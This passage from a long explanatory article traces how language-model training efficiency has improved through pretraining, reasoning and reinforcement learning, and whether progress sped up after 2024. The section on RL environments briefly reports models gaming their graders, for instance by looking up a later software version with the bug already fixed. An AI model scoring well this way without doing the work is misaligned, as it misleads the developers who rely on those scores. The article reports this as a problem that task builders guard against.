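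| 7.5 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 15 billion |
| 3.75 billion | 11.9 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 7.5 billion |

The smallest model has four times the density of the largest and takes a quarter of the operations to run. But it takes 2.7 times as much compute to train, and is the least efficient of the three by that measure. The differences between the models don't come from the discovery of a better method.

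Giving a small model extra training can still be sensible. The extra training takes about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, but each token in use then saves 22.5 billion FLOP, so the small model has needed less computation overall after about 7.5 trillion tokens of use. Before ChatGPT, few companies could expect that much use. A mass market gives developers a reason to build denser models even if their knowledge of how to train them stays the same. Competition for users could therefore have caused the faster growth in density without speeding up algorithmic progress in training.

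### What a small model can match

Microsoft's Phi 4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, scored 53% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, matching OpenAI's GPT-4o from seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's data. Phi 4 also beat GPT-4o on two sets of mathematics problems. On MMLU, however, it scored below the original GPT-4, which had reached 86% in March 2023. The trend has continued since. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the top score on the Artificial Analysis index among open models that run on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months.

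Phi 4's weaker result on MMLU fits a wider pattern reported by Li (2026) in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Li asked models about 1,300 facts of varying obscurity, such as the year a particular museum opened. A model cannot work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them. Among 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Densing Law would predict 1.29 points.

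By contrast, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond and 0.6 on MMLU, both reasoning tests. Li concludes that developers have learned to fit reasoning, but not facts, into fewer parameters. Training aimed at well-known benchmarks would produce a similar pattern, since developers don't train models for questions about obscure museums. Newer models also decline to answer more often when unsure. Li counts these refusals as wrong answers, so this scoring may miss some growth in knowledge.

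## How much did post-training and reasoning add?

Epoch AI estimates that training a model to reason before it answers improved science and mathematics scores about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would have. This estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. Roughly half of the gain comes from longer answers, which cost more each time someone uses the model. The threefold yearly figure for pretraining excludes this gain.

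### How reinforcement learning on checkable problems works

A developer starts with a pretrained model and a stock of problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or programs that have to pass a test. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A grader gives each attempt a score of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
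3. The training program works out how far each score lies above or below the group's average, and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all. Barber and Denain (2026), in *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments*, interviewed 18 people in the field, several of whom wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the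 time.

People don't have to write out the reasoning for the model. Attempts in which it checks a step or tries a second approach succeed more often, so training makes those behaviors more common. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 learned to reflect on its work and change strategy this way, with less need for worked examples from people.

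Pretraining loss barely reflects such improvements. It measures how well a model predicts ordinary human writing on average, mistakes included, and most of that writing contains no problem to solve. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has some of the necessary ability but is of little use to someone who asks once. If training raises the rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, although it may predict Wikipedia articles no better than before.

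### Gains before reasoning models

In December 2023, about nine months before OpenAI introduced o1, Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of gains after pretraining. They searched published papers, without running experiments of their own, for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is a lower limit for the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain.

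In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the most promising one. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Adding the verifier was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements into five kinds. The table gives an example of each:

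| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 for facts and arithmetic, none for translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Getting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | A program that makes a model try, test and revise solutions | Over 10 for coding | None | About 80 times |
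| Choice of solution | A verifier that rates 100 attempts | Over 26 for mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains Davidson and colleagues found were above 5 and many were above 20, while the extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. The largest figures are the least trustworthy. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to earn high ratings from people for following instructions. Its gain was more than 3,900 on those ratings, but little or none on many language benchmarks. For a model trained on scientific papers, one calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million in mathematics. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausibly high.

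Most of the methods in the survey come from papers published between 2020 and 2022. Large gains from methods applied after pretraining therefore predate the competition that followed ChatGPT's release, although ordinary users saw little of them before then.

### Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models

Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same measure to reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match a reasoning model. They then divided this estimate by the compute of the model that OpenAI had probably used as the base for the reasoning model.

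On GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with other pairs of models and two sets of mathematics problems, and got results between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

Epoch AI describes this as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. That fits Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate of 9.6-fold for the transformer, but fits much less well with Gundlach and colleagues' curves, on which the transformer's advantage over an LSTM reaches hundreds-fold at the size of recent models. Researchers also measured the two gains on different tasks, the transformer's on predicting text and the reasoning models' on answering exam questions.

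Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. Users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without "extended thinking", which makes its output 10 to 20 times as long. Training and extra thinking contributed roughly equally to its improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an equal split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2-fold from each.

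This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The OpenAI pairs are also partly guesswork, because o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The estimate is probably too low, because later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes their whole improvement to compute. It therefore overstates the effect of compute and understates how much compute an ordinary model would need to catch up.

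### Why the gain differs between tasks

Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, and raised scores by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning models did much better at competition mathematics, but hardly better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken.

The most likely reason is that a computer can check a mathematical answer easily and reliably, whereas a story is hard to grade. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, also reports in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that reasoning models struggled to improve where the reward was harder to define. Developers have also put the most effort into mathematics and programming, which may explain part of the difference. Some tasks, such as recalling the obscure facts that Li asked about, gain little from more thought.

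Checkable answers explain only part of the gain from reasoning. On a test of creative, open-ended answers, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, which was known for its writing and had probably taken more compute to train. But benchmark questions tend to have definite answers, so the average gain across benchmarks probably exaggerates the gain in ordinary work.

The measure itself adds to the variation, because the same improvement counts as a larger gain when additional pretraining would have helped less. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, a better way of training verifiers raised a mathematics score by 8 points, and 200 times as much pretraining raised it by 20, so the gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the extra pretraining had raised the score by only 10 points, the gain would have been 200^(8/10), or about 70.

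### GPT-5 and the cost of training

OpenAI had trained each new numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did not follow this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still did better on many useful tasks.

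In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a developer using older methods spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the developer gets equal performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. By the usual definition, training has become about nine times as efficient, even if nobody has improved pretraining.

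These sums, like estimates of algorithmic efficiency, cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI ran more experiments. OpenAI's estimated spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A company can therefore need less compute to train the final model but more to work out how to train it.

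Even the compute of the final runs is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 in one list, but elsewhere it estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, even the lower ends of those ranges imply about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice the first estimate.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* states that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's best models came from post-training alone. However, outsiders are not sure of this. Ho and Berg, for example, have doubts about the origin of o3.

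The saving was so large partly because post-training had used so little compute. When post-training makes up 1% of training compute, tripling it raises the total by 2%. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, tripling it doubles the total. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected developers to reach that point soon and then return to larger training runs. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported in December 2026 that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had already used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025.

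### What users pay for later

Longer answers use up some of the compute saved in training. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from these longer answers. In his example, reinforcement learning added about 1% to training compute, but the model then reasoned for about 30 times as long. Ord attributes a larger share of the improvement to longer answers than Ho and Berg do with their even split.

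Longer answers can quickly use up a saving in training compute. In an invented example, two models reach the same score, and both use 100 billion parameters for each token. One takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and gives answers of 500 tokens. The other takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and gives answers of 10,000 tokens, so each answer needs an extra 1.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. After about 47 billion answers, this extra compute equals the amount saved in training. A service that gives a billion answers a day would reach that point in less than seven weeks.

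Ord also used charts that OpenAI published with o1 to compare the gains from reinforcement learning with those from longer reasoning. Letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised its score on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning was an efficient way to improve models only while it was a tiny part of the budget, and that future gains will depend mainly on longer and more expensive answers.

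Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely with longer reasoning, but questions both the 10,000-fold figure and the lasting cost. OpenAI's o1 charts had no numbers on their horizontal axes, and there were few data points. Developers have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since then. Models have also learned to reason more concisely. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold.

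The cost of running models at a fixed level of ability falls quite fast. It stays high for tasks the newest models have only just learned to do, because these usually take the most steps.

### Gains that developers buy

Reinforcement learning needs tasks as well as algorithms, and developers spend heavily on the tasks. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader. The model works on it in an environment, such as a copy of a software project or an imitation of a website. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000.

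A poor task can waste far more money than it cost to buy. The company Mechanize estimates that developers spend around $2,400 on compute for each task during training. Models also find ways to score well without doing the work, such as looking up a later version of the software where the bug is already fixed. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named protection against such cheating as the most important sign of quality.

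The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By July 2026, AI companies' data budgets for the year were on course to exceed $10 billion, and the best software tasks had reached five-figure prices, according to SemiAnalysis analysts quoted by Xu Chao (许超) in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (2026). Compute still costs much more. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

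A compute-equivalent gain can include the effects of both a better algorithm and a better collection of tasks. If a company buys 100,000 tasks at $1,000 each and its model then matches one with ten times the pretraining compute, the measured gain is 10. But a rival that learned the company's training method would still need $100 million worth of tasks to repeat the result. No public study has separated the two contributions, so the tenfold estimate covers both.

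### How efficient has reinforcement learning become?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how results improve with more training. They found that the success rate R on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the initial success rate, and A is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

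Better methods can make the success rate rise faster as compute increases, or raise the maximum it can reach. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised that maximum from 0.52 to 0.61. A compute-equivalent gain can't describe this improvement well. No amount of compute would get the older method to a success rate of 0.55, so the gain at that level would be infinite.

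Khatri and colleagues combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL, which had a higher ceiling than four published recipes, including DeepSeek's. Removing any one technique usually changed the ceiling very little, so the individual gains overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with transformers. Some techniques that looked better in small runs did worse in large ones, so measured progress again depends on scale. Part of the gain came from a scheduling method that reached about the same ceiling in less chip time by keeping chips busy, not by using fewer operations.

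In 2026, researchers have turned to how developers should divide the compute. Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off, in one case at 512. More attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare correct solutions on hard ones. Generating the attempts takes most of the time in each training step, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, so techniques that make a finished model run faster can also speed up this training.

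These studies do not settle Ord's question about very large increases in compute, such as the 10,000-fold increase in his comparison. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that scaling curves accurately predict results in mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but are less accurate in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues' longest test also only doubled the compute, from 50,000 to 100,000 hours.

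There is also no reliable yearly rate. In his guide for Epoch AI, Anson Ho says the main published figure he could find is threefold a year for post-training as a whole. Anthropic gave that figure in its safety policy as an informal estimate, without explaining its reasoning.

### Can these gains be combined with pretraining gains?

If pretraining becomes three times as efficient and post-training gives a fivefold gain on the same test, the combined gain is fifteenfold only if the two gains are independent, which in practice they are not. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only solutions that the pretrained model sometimes produces, so a better pretrained model may gain more from it. On an easy test, however, a better model may gain less because it has less room to improve.

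*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models first on human chess play and then with reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining consistently raised the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. Khatri and colleagues also found that results depended on the starting model. A larger model surpassed a smaller one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

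Double counting is the more common risk. Ho and colleagues' threefold yearly rate covers only pretraining, so multiplying it by a gain from reasoning gives a reasonable rough estimate. The sixfold rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and Scher's 16-fold rate already include some gains from post-training, so multiplying them by ten would count part of the gain twice.

The two stages have also become harder to separate. DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly on the output of an early version of R1, which it had built on the older V2.5. Some of V3's improvement therefore came from reasoning training. Anyone who counts all of V3's improvement as pretraining progress and then adds the full gain from reasoning counts that part twice.

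A further mistake is to treat a single jump as a yearly rate. The table starts from a threefold yearly gain in pretraining and adds one tenfold gain from reasoning, or only the 3.2-fold part that remains without longer answers:

| Gains included | Average yearly gain over two years | Average yearly gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Pretraining and reasoning, without longer answers | 5.3-fold | 3.8-fold |
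| Pretraining and reasoning, with longer answers | 9.5-fold | 4.8-fold |

The average over two years is close to Ho's best guess of tenfold a year for all training. It would stay at that level only if developers found another gain of the same size every two years. A single jump would produce a short period of faster progress, which is one possible explanation for the change that Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates to April 2024.

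## Did the pace change after 2022, and when?

By most measures of ability, language models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. In early 2026, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much more steeply. The main data series start too late to show whether the pace also changed around ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These series track ability or loss, and to convert them into rates of algorithmic progress, researchers need training compute figures that the companies have mostly not published.

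### Four measures of ability

In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers looked for a change of pace in four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from many benchmarks
- METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person
- a mathematics index that combines several sets of problems, from school contests to FrontierMath
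- an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

They fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means a constant pace. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The others included several smooth upward curves, a line with one bend, and separate lines for reasoning models and for all other models.

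A flexible curve can fit past data well but predict later data poorly, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured each curve's error in predicting scores over the following six months. They then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the error again after each addition. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly to make sure that more frequent releases did not look like faster progress, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

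Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump in ability and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. However, some of the smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The date is also less certain, because a smooth curve speeds up gradually and has no turning point.

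WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fit its data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at these conditions. The data also cover only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in pace.

The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may be less general than it looks.

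### How much steeper did the ECI become?

On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. o1-mini beat the previous best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 6.6 points, a gain that would have taken 13 months at 6 points a year.

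The scores behind the 6-point average rose unevenly. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5. Over the next twelve months, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. Some of the speed-up therefore seems to have started before the first reasoning model came out, which would agree with Epoch AI's earlier analysis that put the change in April 2024.

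The slow year after GPT-4 may be partly an illusion. GPT-4's score has a 90% confidence interval of 121 to 130, so progress in 2023 could have been several points. GPT-4 was also unusually far ahead of other models when it came out. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 13 points lower, at 113. A series that begins with GPT-4 shows slow progress and then fast progress, but one that began a year earlier would probably show a fast year first.

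The date also depends on the company. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that the 2024 speed-up came mainly from OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's progress did not speed up that year, but its slope roughly doubled in late 2025. So the two companies' slopes each doubled once, about a year apart, and the slope of the industry's best score did not double twice.

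Epoch AI's scores are evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up later, but the size of the speedup depends heavily on one model. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period ends instead with Claude Opus 4.8, released less than two weeks before Fable 5, the rate is 16 points a year.

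METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart of a similar index that also covers unreleased Anthropic models. The chart's recent trend is 29 points a year. A reader redrew it with different selections of models and found that the data also fit a sudden jump with the arrival of Mythos, a larger line of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). Outsiders have little other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

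### OpenAI's loss curve

Nobody outside the leading companies could follow the pretraining loss of their models until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published a series of losses for 13 of the company's models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should use this measure to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. OpenAI tested every model before any post-training, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

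GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, which corresponds to 40%. The losses of the later models go below 0.8, which corresponds to 45%.

METR fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the correct token therefore grows by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest model, which is still internal, so that model doesn't account for the steeper second line. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*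 (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

The first line fits the years before 2026 poorly. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by about 0.08, as much as the line falls in three and a half years. The loss then hardly changed until GPT-5.3, in February 2026, when it began to fall again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had almost the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those two models came from post-training and reasoning.

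GPT-4.5 does not fit this pattern. It was larger than the models released around the same time, and according to Mowshowitz it reached about the same loss in February 2025 as GPT-5.5 did in April 2026. Part of the steep fall in 2026 therefore brought OpenAI's main models to a loss the company had already reached with a larger model. If METR had tracked only the lowest loss to date, as Epoch AI tracks the highest ECI score, the curve would have dropped in early 2025, stayed level for more than a year and then dropped again.

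In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter argues that the timing of the bend matches what people outside OpenAI already knew about the company's trouble with pretraining and its recovery.

### Is the bend real?

OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. A few files that happen to suit one generation of models can therefore noticeably move the average. This could affect the measured differences between neighbouring models, but chance alone is less likely to explain a fall that continued from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2.

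OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose GPT-4 splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. A new tokeniser splits the same file into 950 longer tokens. A model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 910, but its average is 0.96. It would look worse by about 0.05, which is more than two years of progress on METR's first line.

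An uncorrected tokeniser change could have hidden real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the bend in the trend look sharper than it was. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokeniser again.

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact. OpenAI measured the loss on code, and developers now include more code in training, so newer models should predict code better even if they have improved less at everything else. Sebastian Raschka, who does not doubt the trend, mentions the share of code in the training text as one likely source of gains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

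Some evidence from open models bears on Ord's point. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one kind of text usually did well on the others, and his results were much the same whichever kind he used. This makes it less likely that code gives a misleading picture. But each of Ivanov's three collections combined three sets of text, and single sets agreed less well with each other. OpenAI's curve is based on a single set, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test on another.

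### Anthropic's curve and what loss leaves out

Anthropic responded with its own data on 4 December. Its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also falls over time. Techkoll reports that METR, in an update, judged that Anthropic's loss had probably also begun falling faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than in OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss values can't be compared directly.

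The fall became steeper at both companies in the same year, which is better evidence of a general change than a steeper fall at only one. But the difference between the two companies suggests that much of OpenAI's sharp change comes from its own slow period, so its sevenfold change is not a good estimate for the whole industry.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But according to Techkoll, he writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised models' ability, including their ECI scores, but barely changed the loss. He concludes that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable.

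OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same pretraining loss but ability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Epoch AI's own table lists 129 and 147, because the index shifts slightly when it is updated. Either gap equals more than a year of progress at the recent pace, none of which shows up in the pretraining loss.

Ivanov tried to find out how common this is. He fitted an equation that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. The 19 models he used came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The loss was adjusted for differences between tokenisers. Among models with equal loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models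 as a group improved by 13.3 points a year.

About half of the progress in open models (52%, interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction of text. Post-training and longer answers are the likely causes. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure also holds for the leading closed models. Developers of open models can distil reasoning from stronger models, which may raise their scores without affecting the loss of the pretrained model. The share has clearly varied at OpenAI, where it was close to 100% between GPT-4o and o3.

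### Why do the two measures change at different dates?

Ability kept rising at almost the same pace despite the steep fall in loss after February 2026, which should have sped it up if better prediction makes models more able. The highest ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro, in December 2025, and by 15.0 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026.

Among OpenAI's models alone, the pace changed little, if at all. The score rose by about 10 points a year between o3 and GPT-5.2, and by about 13 points a year between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026). The scores' margins of error could account for the difference. The METR Capability Index, a second measure from METR's tests of skills useful for AI research, shows no change of pace in early 2026 either (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

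On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a short note, which Techkoll describes. They think a model's score depends on how well the pretrained model predicts text, which the loss measures, and on how well the finished model uses many output tokens, for example by working through a problem step by step. Both indices let models write at length, so better use of output tokens raises the scores even when the loss stays the same. The contribution of each factor has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

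This accounts well for 2024 and 2025, when scores rose quickly and OpenAI's loss hardly moved. It accounts less well for 2026. If the two contributions add up and the total kept growing at the same pace, gains from the use of output tokens must have slowed just as pretraining picked up. That could have happened, perhaps because OpenAI moved effort from one to the other, but nobody has shown that it did. The note presents a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

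The mismatch may also come from the scales. A fall of 0.1 in loss on one company's code need not correspond to the same number of ECI points at a loss of 0.9 as at 0.75. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to benchmark scores, and a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

### The series side by side

| Series | First data | Earlier pace | Later pace | Date of change |
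|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best models | 2022 | 6 points a year (non-reasoning models) | 14 points a year | September 2024, perhaps from April |
| METR's time horizon and the mathematics index | Fitted from 2023 | Slower, for non-reasoning models | Two to three times as fast | With the first reasoning models |
| WeirdML index | About a year before reasoning models | Constant | Constant | None found |
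| ECI, Anthropic's models only | 2023 | About 13 points a year | 16 to 22 points a year | Late 2025 |
| OpenAI's loss on code | 2022 | Fell 0.022 a year | Fell 0.156 a year | February 2026 |
| Anthropic's loss | Before 2026 | Fell steadily | Probably fell faster | 2026 |
| Capability density | 2020 | 6-fold a year | 14-fold a year | Compared before and after ChatGPT |

None of these rows, except perhaps the last, is a rate of efficiency progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a rough conversion between capability gains and compute, in which ten times the training compute adds a bit more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That gap is about 24 points on the ECI, so ten times the compute adds roughly 9 points. A rise of 6 points a year then corresponds to effective compute growing about fivefold a year, and a rise of 14 points to about fortyfold.

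These figures are as rough as that conversion, but they show that a change of slope on such a scale is larger than it sounds. The score rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the slope squares the yearly growth factor in effective compute.

Finding algorithmic progress still requires dividing the fivefold or fortyfold gain by the growth in training compute. By this calculation, better methods account for none of the earlier, fivefold gain if developers' training runs also grew fivefold a year, and for all of it if the runs did not grow. Part of the later gain also comes from longer answers.

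The same ambiguity affects the loss curves. In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. If that held for OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.91 to 0.81 could come from a training run ten times as large, from methods ten times as efficient, or from any combination that multiplies to ten. Comparing the training compute of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 would help separate the two, since the models had similar losses 14 months apart. If GPT-5.5 took a quarter of the compute, pretraining became four times as efficient in that time, and if it took the same amount, efficiency did not improve. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, and Anthropic has said little more than that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of release date, which would resolve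 much of the ambiguity.

Independent researchers can avoid the problem by training the models themselves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its own training data. The benchmark results are noisier. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year. The experiment measures efficiency directly both before and after 2022, but these totals are averages over the whole period, so they cannot show when any change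 in pace happened. The largest of these runs also used less than a ten-millionth of the compute of the largest modern runs.

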